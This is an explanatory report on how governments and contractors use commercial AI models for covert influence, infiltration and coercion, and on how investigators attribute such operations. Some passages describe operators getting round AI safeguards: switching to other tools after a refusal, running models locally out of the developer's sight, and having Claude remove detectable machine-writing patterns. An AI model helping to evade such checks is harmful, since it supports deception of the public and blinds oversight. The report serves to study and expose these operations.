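# How states use AI in covert influence, infiltration and coercion

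## What these operations are and who can see them

Governments have long used fake identities and front organisations to sway opinion abroad, get close to people with secrets or influence, and frighten critics living in other countries. In the past few years, they and their contractors have used AI systems for parts of this work, often commercial ones such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude.

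Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operation from that year that had most of the usual parts. The holder of a single Claude account campaigned against the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, and against United Nations experts who had criticised the conduct of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in Sudan. The operator created a front institution (an organisation that hides its true sponsor), in this case a human rights group that copied the identity of a real Swiss one and published state-written reports. The operator also used Claude to write testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council, with a rule that neither speech could mention the UAE, and ran about 300 fake social media accounts. Anthropic linked the work to UAE government officials with high confidence and banned the account.

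### Influence, infiltration and coercion

These activities differ in what the operator wants from the target. In a covert influence operation, the operator wants to change the target's opinion or decision and hides who is behind the effort. Companies define such operations differently. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) includes the hidden identity or intention in its definition. Anthropic writes that operators "typically" conceal their role, so its definition also covers some work for state broadcasters that others would call propaganda.

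Infiltration means gaining a trusted position in a group, employer or institution by lying about one's identity or purpose. The operator wants access and doesn't need to change anyone's political views. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes people who used ChatGPT to write résumés for invented applicants, then applied for remote jobs under those names.

Coercion means changing what a target does by threatening or imposing harm. It can work without changing the target's beliefs, as when a dissident stops posting because the police have visited a parent. When a state coerces its critics abroad, this is usually called transnational repression. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives the fullest example of coercion so far. A ChatGPT user with ties to Chinese law enforcement described a programme of "cyber special operations" whose staff forged documents,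 filed abusive complaints against dissidents' accounts and posed as US officials to intimidate critics.

Influence, infiltration and coercion are better as labels for acts than for operators, because a single operator may do all three in the same month. Anthropic found a China-based user who offered people in Syria money for information on Uyghur units in the new Syrian army, which is infiltration. The same user noted which targets still had family in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live, and this information could be used to coerce them. The user also planned a campaign to discredit Uyghur journalists abroad, which is covert influence.

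Open propaganda can look similar to these operations, but its sponsor is visible. The Carnegie Endowment's *What Makes An Influence Operation Malign* includes transparency of origin among its tests. A Russian state channel that broadcasts under its own name passes that test, however slanted the broadcast. But the same person can do both open and covert work. Anthropic banned a contractor who wrote articles for Sputnik's Spanish-language service and fed the same kind of material to a Telegram channel that posed as independent.

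Ordinary fraudsters use the same disguises to get money. OpenAI describes scams as a sequence in which the scammer contacts a stranger, stirs up strong emotion and then extracts payment. One group in Cambodia ran a fake website for the FBI's internet crime unit to collect a fee from victims. Chinese operators who pose as US officials use much the same trick to try to silence their victims.

Computer intrusion targets devices and accounts. A Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report copied whole mailboxes from drone manufacturers and took over the WhatsApp accounts of former Ukrainian officials. The group also deceived people, using tricks such as fake login pages, but only to get access to passwords and devices. Intruders can also give what they steal to propagandists. According to the record at openparliament.ca, Ben Nimmo, who by 2024 was OpenAI's principal investigator of influence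 operations, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that few operations had a visible impact, and that the most notable was the one in which Russia stole and leaked material in the United States in 2016.

### What the AI tools contribute

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text and writes new text on request. Operators use it to draft posts, translate, invent biographies and summarise what their targets publish. Much of the benefit is that they can produce more text. A Kenyan operator in Anthropic's report decided on the message, then ordered political posts in batches of 50 and told Claude to make them look spontaneous. The rest of the benefit is help with tasks the operator lacks the skill to do. The user who approached people in Syria knew no Arabic, so Claude drafted messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they came in. Language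 models also write software, and a Turkish company used Claude to build the dashboards from which it ran about a thousand fake accounts aimed at Malaysian voters.

Image generators produce cartoons, doctored photographs and faces for fake personas (invented people whom an operator presents as real). Voice generators can imitate a particular speaker from recordings, and an Iranian operator used this technique to clone the voices of three Iranian writers. Video generators make a face move and talk. A network that Anthropic linked to the Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group, animated artificial presenters who looked like average Iranians and spoke Persian. OpenAI found that users likely based in China discussed face-swapping software, which lays one person's face over another's in a video, with ChatGPT.

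An AI agent uses tools to carry out a series of steps with little human input. The Mojahedin-linked network had a shared agent. Each workspace had memory files with approved sources, banned words and rules for managing accounts, so the agent could keep producing material without someone directing every session. Much automation is simpler. In Bangladesh, a script belonging to one person, whom Anthropic does not identify, repeatedly prompted Claude for 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 descriptions for an image generator. The script only repeated a fixed request, so it would be a stretch to call it an agent.

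Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where the developer cannot monitor them or cut them off. Anthropic ran into this problem when a consultant used Claude to write surveillance software for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished system ran on local models, so banning the consultant ended the engineering help but did not disable the system. The Chinese "cyber special operations" also relied on locally run models, according to the status reports that OpenAI read.

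### From troll farms to language models

In *Elections, AI, and Influence Campaigns*, Swed and Giemza date the mass production of online disinformation to 2014, when Russia flooded Ukraine with it. For the 2016 US presidential election, hundreds of workers at the Internet Research Agency, a "troll farm" in St Petersburg, ran fake accounts on several social media platforms. This required an office and paid staff who could pass for Americans in writing.

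Computer-generated faces began to appear on fake accounts in about 2019. They gave operators a small advantage over stolen profile photos because they have no original that someone could find by searching the web.

On 30 May 2024 OpenAI published its first report on influence operations. GZERO Media's *Generative influence using AI to sow chaos online* called it the first major move of this kind by an AI company rather than a social media platform. OpenAI had closed the accounts of five operations, of which two were Russian, one was Chinese, one was Iranian and one was run by STOIC, a commercial firm in Israel. They had used its models for fairly modest jobs: writing comments, translating, making up names and biographies, and making small fixes to code. All five mixed the results with older kinds of material, such as posts written by people and copied memes. In Michigan Public's *OpenAI removes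 influence operations tied to Russia, China and Israel*, Nimmo said the operations had poor results because AI supplies content but no credible way of getting it to people.

By 2026, influence operations were using AI for more than writing. The nine operations in Anthropic's report used Claude to write, but several also used it to run their organisations. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic had Claude draft employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and asked it which staff to keep and which to dismiss.

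### What each observer sees

The most important observers of these operations are AI companies, platforms, employers and governments. Each sees a different part of an operation, and no observer can follow one from the first plan to its last effect.

AI companies can see these operations at an early stage. According to OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), operators mostly turn to a model after they have obtained email addresses and social media accounts but before they publish anything. The company can read their plans, drafts and sometimes office paperwork. Users are often candid. For example, Iranian operators hid their location from Anthropic with foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which disguise where a connection comes from, but then named their employers in conversation with Claude.

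AI companies can see little of what happens after an operation's material is published. In the UAE case, Anthropic's overview of trends describes testimony delivered in a live session of the Human Rights Council, but its case study says the company cannot confirm that the testimony reached its intended audience. Companies also lose track of operators who switch tools. ChatGPT refused when the user with ties to Chinese law enforcement asked it to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI learned that the campaign had apparently gone ahead only because the same user came back to have status reports edited. The reports and dashboards that companies see are produced by the operators for their bosses or paying clients. The Malaysian dashboards showed millions of views for one official, a figure Anthropic could not check.

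Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says it picked its most notable and novel cases, so they don't show what is typical. OpenAI was itself a target of one of the two campaigns described in its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), so it has a stake in how readers see the matter.

Social media platforms can see when accounts were created, which ones post together, and who follows and replies to them. This puts platforms in the best position to spot coordinated inauthentic behaviour, the industry's term for accounts that act together while misleading people about who they are. The posts alone seldom reveal an operation. Nimmo told the Canadian committee that most of what such operations have published is ordinary opinion for or against some politician and breaks no rule. Platforms don't see an operation's planning or its activity on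 sites they don't run.

The Iranian operation STORM-2035 shows how companies can uncover more of an operation by sharing what each of them finds. In August 2024 Microsoft exposed a set of websites. OpenAI used that lead to search its own records and found the same people using ChatGPT to write posts for X and Instagram. It shared the finding, and Meta then linked the Instagram account to a 2021 Iranian campaign aimed at Scotland, a connection nobody had made publicly before.

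Employers have the narrowest view. Each sees a résumé, an interview and, if it hires the person, some work, so a false applicant looks like any other candidate. OpenAI saw operators using automated loops to produce tailored résumés in bulk, and drafting messages about payments and which persona to use. An employer cannot see that pattern unless it shares information with other employers.

Governments can intercept messages, seize computers and web domains, and compel companies to hand over records, so they can uncover orders and payments that are hard to find any other way. Atlas News' *Threat intelligence report shows ChatGPT use in influence operations* (2024) recounts that the FBI seized domains of the International Union of Virtual Media, an Iranian outlet, though the outlet kept a website and a few accounts with tiny followings. The US Treasury has linked Doppelganger, one of the two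 Russian operations in OpenAI's first report, to the Kremlin. The main weakness of government disclosures is that agencies protect their sources, so the public often gets an attribution, a judgement of who ran or ordered the operation, without the evidence for it. Governments' willingness to speak also varies. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported that the US government was pulling back from exposing influence campaigns as AI was speeding them up.

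Journalists and independent researchers fill some of the gaps, and sometimes prompt an investigation. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to the operator in the Central African Republic, and Axios used leaked company documents to report on GoLaxy, a Chinese firm that seems to have built AI-driven influence operations aimed at Taiwan and Hong Kong. But outsiders work mainly from public data. According to a Carnegie Endowment handbook (2022), a research tool for Facebook that showed 342 shares of a link was counting only public pages, public groups and verified profiles, and private sharing might have added thousands.

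### The Breakout Scale

Operators have good reason to exaggerate their influence. Before the 2018 US elections, the Internet Research Agency boasted that it had already interfered, but by Nimmo's account it had run perhaps 100 Instagram accounts, which were already gone. To avoid relying on such claims, most investigators now use the scale in Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale*, which the Brookings Institution published in 2020. It is based on how many platforms carry the material and how many separate communities come across it, both of which anyone can check. A community here is a group of like-minded people with a common source of news, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper.

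| Category | How far the material has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | "Tech and Tariffs", a China-linked campaign on X against US technology policy, as rated by OpenAI |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that placed forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums, usually without any response from real users |
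| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network, in late 2020, when its material began to spread among influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, Britain and Venezuela |
| Four | Mainstream media repeat it uncritically | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that included two tweets from Internet Research Agency accounts |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians amplify it | Jeremy Corbyn, then Britain's opposition leader, presenting trade documents that Secondary Infektion had leaked, before the 2019 election |
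| Six | It causes a policy response or other real-world action, or poses a credible risk of doing so | Pakistan's government summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event that the Indian Chronicles network had run |

The examples for Categories Two to Six come from Nimmo's chapter in the Carnegie Endowment handbook, where he also tightened the top category. In 2020 a call for violence was enough to reach Category Six. By 2022 he wanted signs that the operators both intended and appeared able to bring something about, and a generic threat no longer counted.

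A campaign's rating can change over time. Spamouflage was mostly in Category Two, with cartoon-cat accounts on Twitter sharing each other's posts, but one of its videos reached Category Five when Venezuela's foreign minister shared it with 1.7 million followers. Nimmo meant the scale to measure potential impact, since people who see a message may well ignore it. The scale suits campaigns that want a mass audience better than those that do not, a limit that *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* discusses.

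Raters also apply Nimmo's scale unevenly. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi production line in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels across three platforms, but found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond those channels. By Nimmo's wording, that looks more like Category Two. Anthropic's only Category Four operation, in the Central African Republic, reached listeners mainly through a radio station that Russia's Wagner Group had founded and funded. Local news outlets also carried the material, which supports the rating, but a broadcast on a station the sponsor set up is a weaker kind of breakout than a newspaper reporting a fake tweet as real.

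## What makes an operation state-sponsored

Covert posts that help a government can look the same whether they come from its own officials, a firm it has hired or someone who just agrees with it. To show that a state sponsored an operation, investigators need to find out who did the work, who paid for it and who chose the message, since these may be different people.

### Four relations to a government

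In the simplest case, a government agency runs the operation with its own staff. Anthropic traced three Iranian accounts to people who worked within or on behalf of named state propaganda institutions. One of these institutions, the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, belongs to the culture ministry. The user linked to it wrote plans with Claude that carried its official branding.

A government can also pay a private firm to do the work. The firm supplies the staff and gives the government a way to deny involvement. The Social Design Agency, a Moscow public relations firm, is the best-documented example.

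An operation is aligned without proven direction if it serves a government's interests but nobody has found evidence that the government ordered or paid for it. The Bangladeshi operator who mass-produced invented news favoured the Awami League, which has been out of power since 2024. Some of the stories also suited India. Anthropic found no evidence that the party or any state had directed or funded the work. If a matching message were enough to suspect a state, India would be a suspect here without any other evidence against it.

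Finally, investigators sometimes identify the commercial firm that ran an operation but not its client, who might be a government, a political party, a company or a rich individual.

The labels "aligned" and "unknown client" reflect gaps in the evidence as much as the nature of the operation. A new leak or witness can quickly change the label, as happened with the Israeli firm STOIC.

### What counts as evidence

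An operation's own paperwork is the most useful evidence an AI company can see. Users in China asked ChatGPT to write and polish reports on their own work, including one on how to build up believable Facebook accounts. Such reports are good evidence of who the operators are, but weaker evidence of who gave the orders, because staff often don't know.

Account data include phone numbers, sign-up details and the places a user connects from. Anthropic combined such data with public sources to tie one of the Iranian accounts to a director-level official at the Bina Cultural Observatory, a state body. Location is weak evidence by itself because it is easy to disguise. In *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), Alethea, a commercial firm that tracks online manipulation, describes more than 1,000 accounts that spread Russian material before the US midterm elections. Most had location labels on X that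 pointed to Turkey. Alethea rejected the possibility of a Turkish sponsor, partly because the material attacked Turkey.

An operation's language helps narrow down who is behind it. One group of ChatGPT users wrote in Simplified Chinese and asked for risk assessments of protests, petitioners and incidents involving the police. OpenAI noted that people in China's public security system use this terminology. But a contractor writing for the police would use it too.

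Payment records are harder to explain away. Forbidden Stories, a network of investigative journalists, analysed leaked financial tables from a Russian influence organisation that spent about $750,000 a month coordinating its political and media work. It paid up to $600 for an article in Benin, $2,500 for one in Argentina and $10,000 for one about Libya. *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* (Bernhard, 2026) used hacked files to identify the financiers of John Mark Dougan, an American in Russia who runs fake news sites. Payments prove a business relationship, though the recipient may not know where the money came from.

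Leaked documents can show the orders themselves, if they are genuine. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) examined 73 files attributed to the Social Design Agency, most of them without its logo. European officials and researchers thought the files were real because they resembled documents that the US Justice Department and European media had disclosed in 2024. Baker and Bengani also used historical records of internet addresses to confirm that all 42 websites shown in the files' screenshots had existed. Almost all had been on the same Russian server, whose address also appears in the files, and that match would be hard to fake.

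Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026) warn in *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West* that many files from the same leak have no clear author, so even when a file is genuine, it is often uncertain whether the plan began with the agency or with the Kremlin. The files also name people who may not have known whom they were dealing with. One of them, retired US general Paul Vallely, told the reporters he had no formal relationship with any Russian entity.

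Court documents vary a lot in strength as evidence. In 2024 an FBI agent stated in an affidavit that the Social Design Agency was under the "direction and control" of Russia's Presidential Administration. An affidavit is sworn but gives only one side's account, so a conviction is stronger evidence. A court in Serbia convicted three men who had left pigs' heads outside mosques and cultural centres around Paris in September 2025, and found that Russian intelligence had directed them. In the leaked files, however, the operation appears as a project of the Social Design Agency and its overseers in the Presidential Administration. Both accounts may be right, since several Russian bodies could have worked together. It is much clearer that Russia was responsible than what role any one office played.

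A denial by itself is weak evidence either way, because guilty and innocent parties both have reason to issue one. The International Burke Institute, a think tank that OpenAI places at the centre of a Russian operation, rejected the charge. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, quotes the institute's argument that other people's use of its publications doesn't prove coordination or funding. This is correct as a general rule and a good reason to ask for evidence beyond shared content.

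### What "high confidence" means

Investigators often attach a confidence level to an attribution. The US intelligence agencies defined the levels they use in a January 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election. High confidence generally means that a judgement rests on good information from several sources, though it may still be wrong. Moderate confidence, which companies tend to call medium, means that the information is credible and plausible but too limited or too poorly corroborated to support high confidence. Low confidence means that the information is fragmentary or doubtful, or that there are questions about the sources.

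Agencies can assign different confidence levels to the same judgment. In that assessment, the CIA and FBI had high confidence that Vladimir Putin had wanted to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had only moderate confidence. AI companies use the same terms, but their thresholds may not match the agencies' or each other's.

Confidence is different from likelihood. Someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times can be highly confident that the chance of heads is 50 per cent. An investigator can think a government is probably responsible but have low confidence in that estimate, because one new document could overturn it.

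It also matters which claim a confidence level applies to. Anthropic judged with low confidence that the China-based user who tried to recruit informants in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security, not an officer of the service. The user had drafted bids and brochures for government clients, which suggests a vendor. But Anthropic described the operation as aligned with China's government without any such qualification.

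Alethea attributes the accounts aimed at the midterms to the Kremlin in two steps. First, it has high confidence that they belong to Doppelgänger, the long-running Russian operation, because they resemble earlier waves in how they spread posts, disguise links, copy news sites and register web addresses. Alethea concedes that commercial vendors sell some of these methods, so this match depends on the combination. Second, it relies on the US Justice Department, sanctions and earlier leaks to link Doppelgänger to the Kremlin. If those sources were wrong, the accounts would still match Doppelgänger, but the sponsor would be different.

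### The Chinese firm with provincial clients

OpenAI's June 2026 report covers two groups of accounts that could both loosely be called "Chinese state operations". One, which OpenAI calls "Data Center Bandwagon", posed as ordinary Americans to complain about electricity prices. OpenAI judged that its users were probably a social media team at a private technology company. The company worked for provincial governments in China.

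That puts the firm in the contractor category, but it doesn't prove that a province ordered this campaign. A provincial government has no obvious reason to care about capacity auctions on an American power grid. The same users also tried to produce insults against Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li", which is closer to what Chinese authorities are known to want. A national body might have passed work down through a province, or the firm might have been trying out material to impress its clients. OpenAI doesn't name the firm or the provinces, or explain how it learned about the clients, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

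The evidence of state sponsorship is weaker for the "Tech and Tariffs" group. These users called their accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments, and asked for content that would benefit China. OpenAI concluded that they were probably supporting the interests of the Communist Party but could not establish which institution they belonged to. On present evidence, the group is aligned with the state but not proven to be directed by it. The users' police vocabulary makes an official link likely, and OpenAI may well hold data that would settle the question.

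### The Social Design Agency

On paper, the Social Design Agency is an ordinary private company. Baker and Bengani write that its head, Ilya Gambashidze, founded it in 2002. Shomrim's *Leaked Kremlin Files Reveal Russian Plot to Spread Chaos Across Europe* dates the founding to 2017 and describes a business experienced in political campaigns and public relations. The agency also advertises like a private company. VSquare, a Central European investigative outlet, describes a leaked promotional video that seems to have been meant for potential partners. It shows Gambashidze at a computer in a camouflage hoodie and advertises "300 media outlets, 20 think tanks" on the screen. VSquare calls the Presidential Administration a key client.

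The relationship looks different inside the firm. According to RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax*, the 2026 leak came from a communications platform that Kremlin officials and agency employees shared. Users went by false names, but a spreadsheet in the leak matches one, "Kristin Kiler", to Sofia Zakharova, a senior official in the Presidential Administration. She discussed funding and approvals, and in one chat she was waiting for a go-ahead from "SVK", the initials of Sergei Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy chief of staff. After an earlier leak in 2024, she demanded to know why Gambashidze had kept notes of closed meetings. Another user told her how often Gambashidze had been in the office.

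Clients don't usually monitor the attendance of a contractor's boss. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026) goes further, reporting from hacked correspondence that the Presidential Administration and Gambashidze set up the team together in 2022 and that its members include Foreign Ministry staff. So although the agency is legally a contractor, it works much like a government department.

The distinction still has practical effects. A private firm can take other clients, and Russia can disown it. Western governments can also sanction it as a company, as the United States, Britain and the European Union have done. In May 2026 Britain also sanctioned 49 people who worked for the agency, including writers, translators and video makers. Neither the agency nor the Presidential Administration answered Laine and colleagues' requests for comment, and the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, did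 not reply to Baker and Bengani.

### LKM, BBS and STOIC

Anthropic found that LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, had used Claude to fill about 70 fake news websites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The sites' domains were registered from France within ten weeks in mid-2025, and all the sites ran from one shared setup, which led investigators to a single account. The network sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. This suggests a business with several customers, because a government promoting one message would have little use for opposite slants.

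The network did give special treatment to one subject, the Democratic Republic of Congo. Its 318 articles on the country usually supported the government in its dispute with Rwanda and on mineral deals. On 11 September 2025, several sites published nearly identical articles on the dispute within three minutes. Most of the network's early fake followers on X also had ties to Congo. Anthropic thought that one or more customers might have a stake in the conflict, but found no evidence that any government directed the work. The Congolese government is an obvious suspect, but a mining company or a politician with interests in Congo could want the same coverage, and nobody has published a record of who paid for it.

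The Istanbul company BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri was behind the fake accounts aimed at Malaysian voters. It sold access to a platform that combined census data with millions of voter records to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies. One request was for a million artificial views for the sitting prime minister's account, and the operators invented allegations against an opposition politician. BBS also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, though Anthropic found no evidence that it got one.

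The Malaysian government may have been the client, but a firm trying to win a government contract has a reason to do favours for the prime minister without being asked, and a party ally could also have paid. The platform's fake news site reprinted articles from Russian and Chinese state media with the source removed. This doesn't show that Russia or China was the client, since free articles are useful to anyone with a fake news site to fill. Unless evidence of a payment appears, BBS belongs with LKM among firms whose clients are unknown.

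STOIC was in much the same position when OpenAI named it in May 2024. A week later, *The New York Times* reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned a campaign from STOIC and set aside about $2 million for it. Hundreds of fake accounts posed as Americans and urged members of Congress, especially Black Democrats, to support funding for Israel's military. The newspaper relied on documents and four current and former members of the ministry. The ministry denied involvement and any connection with STOIC.

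The newspaper's report is more convincing than the ministry's denial, which conflicts with the newspaper's documents and with the accounts of people who worked there. An AI company could hardly have found this out from its own records, because a firm's staff can write thousands of posts without mentioning the customer. The same may be true of LKM and BBS. A finding of "no evidence of direction by any government" therefore doesn't mean that no government was involved.

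### PRISONBREAK

*We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful public attempt at attribution in a case without leaks. It examines PRISONBREAK, its name for a network of more than 50 X accounts that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. The researchers, most of whom work at the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had high confidence that the network was coordinated and fake. All the accounts were created in 2023, but 99.5 per cent of their posts came after January 2025. About half the accounts had apparently registered with the same obscure email domain.

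The main clue to the sponsor is timing. On 23 June 2025, Israeli aircraft struck Evin Prison in Tehran between about 11:17 and 12:18. At 12:05, during the strikes, one of the accounts posted an AI-generated video of the prison entrance being hit. Within the hour, the network had an edited second video ready and was calling on people to go to the prison and free the inmates. Fittarelli and colleagues concluded that the operators probably knew of the attack in advance.

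They then compared competing hypotheses, a method of checking each piece of evidence against every suspect and looking above all for what doesn't fit. They gave a high likelihood to the Israeli government, acting alone or through a contractor. They gave a medium-high likelihood to the United States, which might also have known about the strike and had the technical means. The case against the United States was weaker because US officials apparently didn't know in advance about a later Israeli strike in Qatar, and the accounts were active during Middle Eastern working hours. They gave a third government a low likelihood.

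Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. Israel's foreign minister reposted the fake video, but many people who wanted the Iranian government to fall might have done the same. The working hours also fit Eastern Europe and parts of East Africa. The suspects include only governments, not exiled Iranian groups, though such a group would also have needed advance knowledge of the strike. Fittarelli and colleagues acknowledge that a professional team could conceivably have made the video quickly without any warning, but they find this less likely. They state that they cannot conclusively attribute the network.

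A later article, IBTimes UK's *Israeli-Linked Project Reportedly Using AI to Generate Fake Iranian Victims*, recounts an investigation by the Israeli outlets *Haaretz* and *TheMarker* into a separate Israeli-funded campaign. That campaign used fake Persian-speaking personas to promote Reza Pahlavi, the son of Iran's last shah. The reporting makes it more plausible that Israel would sponsor such work, but it doesn't identify who ran the PRISONBREAK accounts. Israel is the most likely sponsor, and whether an agency or a contractor did the work is unknown.

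### US military interest in AI-made personas

The US military has shown interest in the same tools. *Unheard Voice*, a 2022 report by the research firm Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, described pro-Western accounts aimed at the Middle East and Central Asia. Some of the fake personas had computer-generated faces. Meta later linked the part of the network on its platforms to "individuals associated with the US military", which does not identify who gave the order.

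*The Intercept* reported in 2024 on a procurement document from Joint Special Operations Command, which oversees the military's most secret units. The command wanted technology to create photographs, video and audio for online personas that would look like unique human beings but not exist. The document does not show that the command bought or used the technology.

The US military's use of fake accounts is better established. Reuters reported in 2024 that the Pentagon had used them to discredit a Chinese Covid vaccine in the Philippines. A senior defence official acknowledged the propaganda effort, an admission that sponsors rarely make.

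### Bias in the published record

Much of the public evidence on AI-assisted operations comes from two American companies, and each sees only its own users. Their reports could easily distort how much of this activity appears to come from each country. OpenAI doesn't allow access from China, and Anthropic blocks Iran, so operators in those countries need a VPN and may stand out more than a marketing agency in Virginia. OpenAI also says its mission includes stopping "authoritarian regimes and their proxies", which gives it a stated reason to look for some governments' operations in particular. A Western agency that ran a model on its own computers would never appear in these reports.

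The companies can reply that they have also exposed operations from friendly countries. Of the nine influence cases it published in September 2026, Anthropic traced two to the Russian state, one to Iran and one to the UAE, a US partner. It traced two more to the firms in France and Turkey, and the other three to political operators in Bangladesh and Kenya and to an Iranian exile movement. None was Chinese, although China features heavily in the same report's chapter on surveillance. Both campaigns in OpenAI's June report, however, came from China.

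The reply shows that the companies don't report only on America's rivals, but their reports still aren't a fair sample. They can also undercount rivals' operations. OpenAI's reports may miss most of what China does, because China's "cyber special operations" favour locally run models. The reports are good evidence that particular operations happened, but poor evidence of which country runs the most. The case against Russia depends on them least, because it also rests on leaks, sanctions and a criminal conviction.

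The companies' own interests are a separate problem. OpenAI, which needs data centres to train and run its models, published a report linking criticism of data centres to China. Readers could then suspect that Americans who worry about their electricity bills are repeating foreign propaganda. The report also covers an attack on OpenAI itself, in which fake accounts falsely claimed their ChatGPT data had been compromised.

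In OpenAI's defence, it called the debate over data centres legitimate and wrote that the operators were using existing concerns. It found no sign that the operators had shifted public opinion. It also pointed to earlier campaigns against rare-earth mining companies, which the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security firm Mandiant had attributed to a pro-Chinese network. Those campaigns show that Chinese operators have attacked foreign companies in strategic industries before.

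The evidence is better for the data-centre posts than for the attack on OpenAI. OpenAI could match the data-centre posts on X to what users had asked ChatGPT to produce, but none of the posts in the attack seemed to contain text from its models. OpenAI linked them to the "Tech and Tariffs" users because the accounts reposted each other and once quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. That is reasonable evidence of coordination but little evidence of who ordered it. Outside researchers could test the link if X and OpenAI gave them the account records. Fittarelli and colleagues also lacked such records, so they could not identify who ran PRISONBREAK.

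## Fake personas and networks of fake accounts

People mostly encounter covert influence operations through accounts that seem to belong to ordinary people. Some of these accounts have a face, a job and years of posts, and others have little more than a name. AI has made the detailed accounts much cheaper to produce, but some of the largest networks still use accounts with little detail.

### Invented, impersonated and openly automated accounts

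An Instagram profile described "Ani", a fake persona, as a 25-year-old who lived between Berlin and Yerevan and had honest opinions about Armenia. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) traces Ani's network to ANO Dialog, an organisation founded by Moscow's city government. The network promoted the Strong Armenia party before Armenia's June 2026 election.

Impersonation uses a real person's name. Another Russian network in Meta's report ran Telegram channels that posed as prominent Ukrainian politicians. This lets the operator use the politician's reputation, but the real politician can object in public.

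Some automated accounts, such as bots that post earthquake alerts, are openly labeled as run by software, so automation alone doesn't make an account fake. People can also run fake accounts by hand, as staff at the Internet Research Agency did when they typed many of their posts themselves.

Operators use the same techniques to create fake journalists, as in the two campaigns covered by OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, and fake recruiters who approach people with access to secrets. Most of the accounts described below posed as ordinary citizens.

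### The layers of a fake persona

A persona first needs a biography. Troll farm employees had to invent a name, home town, job and opinions for each one, and had to know the target country well enough to avoid mistakes. A language model can now write hundreds of biographies in several languages, though a person still has to decide what kinds of people a campaign needs. Anthropic banned an account that it tied to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. The user had Claude write posts in Persian, Arabic, English and German for personas on both sides of Iranian politics. The user also had more than 255 invented accounts, which Anthropic thinks nobody had used yet.

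Operators of fake accounts used to copy photos from strangers' profiles. Early image generators gave them faces that nobody could trace, but usually only one portrait of each. Operators can now generate many photos of the same invented person, as well as videos of that person talking. Meta uses the term "full-stack synthetic personas" for accounts whose photos, videos, biographies and sometimes research articles all come from AI. The faces in ANO Dialog's videos matched the profile photos, a match that Meta believes would once have taken a lot of manual work. Meta could still recognise most AI-generated video by forensic analysis. Some operators still prefer real faces. An Iranian network aimed at Nigeria and South Africa laid activist symbols over photos of local people.

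When staff wrote every post themselves, one person's writing habits could show up in all the accounts they ran. A language model can give each account its own tone or copy an existing writer. The Russian operator in the Central African Republic exported posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels to analyse and imitate their style. Machine-written text also has recognisable patterns, so operators in several of Anthropic's cases asked Claude to remove them.

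An account's posting history is harder to fake. A new account that posts only about an election looks suspicious, so operators have long mixed politics with small talk. In 2017 *The Daily Beast* reported on Jenna Abrams, an Internet Research Agency persona who gained about 70,000 followers, partly with comments on celebrities. AI can write as much small talk as operators need, but it can't change the creation date that the platform records for an account. Operators therefore buy old accounts or prepare new ones well in advance. Before Hungary's 2026 election, a Russian network created some of its Facebook pages months early and filled them with legitimate news. It renamed its pages all at once just before the campaign.

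A persona meant to win someone's trust also needs a record of past conversations, unlike an account that posts once and never replies. Someone who tells a new friend about a sick mother on Monday will expect the friend to remember on Friday. When people ran the accounts, they had to take notes or leave each account with the same employee. With AI, the operator can save old conversations in a file that the model reads before it replies.

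Finally, fake personas need friends and followers to pass as real people. Staff at a troll farm could like and share each other's posts, and operators could buy followers. Software can now also write comments that respond to what a post says. In one Israeli influence-for-hire network, clusters of automated accounts left AI-written comments under the main accounts' posts to make them look popular, a method the operators called "Mother-Child". Meta removed the network's 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts. About 248,000 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts, though some of those followers may have been fake too.

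Every covert network in Meta's report used generative AI in some form. AI has helped operators most with biographies, faces and writing. Old accounts and real friends still take time or money to acquire, and operators who don't build these up themselves usually take over or buy an identity that already has them.

### From Meliorator to a model that makes choices

Software could do much of this work even before AI models began to make decisions for the accounts, as an early Russian state system shows. In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized two web domains and searched 968 X accounts belonging to a Russian "bot farm", a large set of automated accounts. Many of the accounts purported to belong to Americans.

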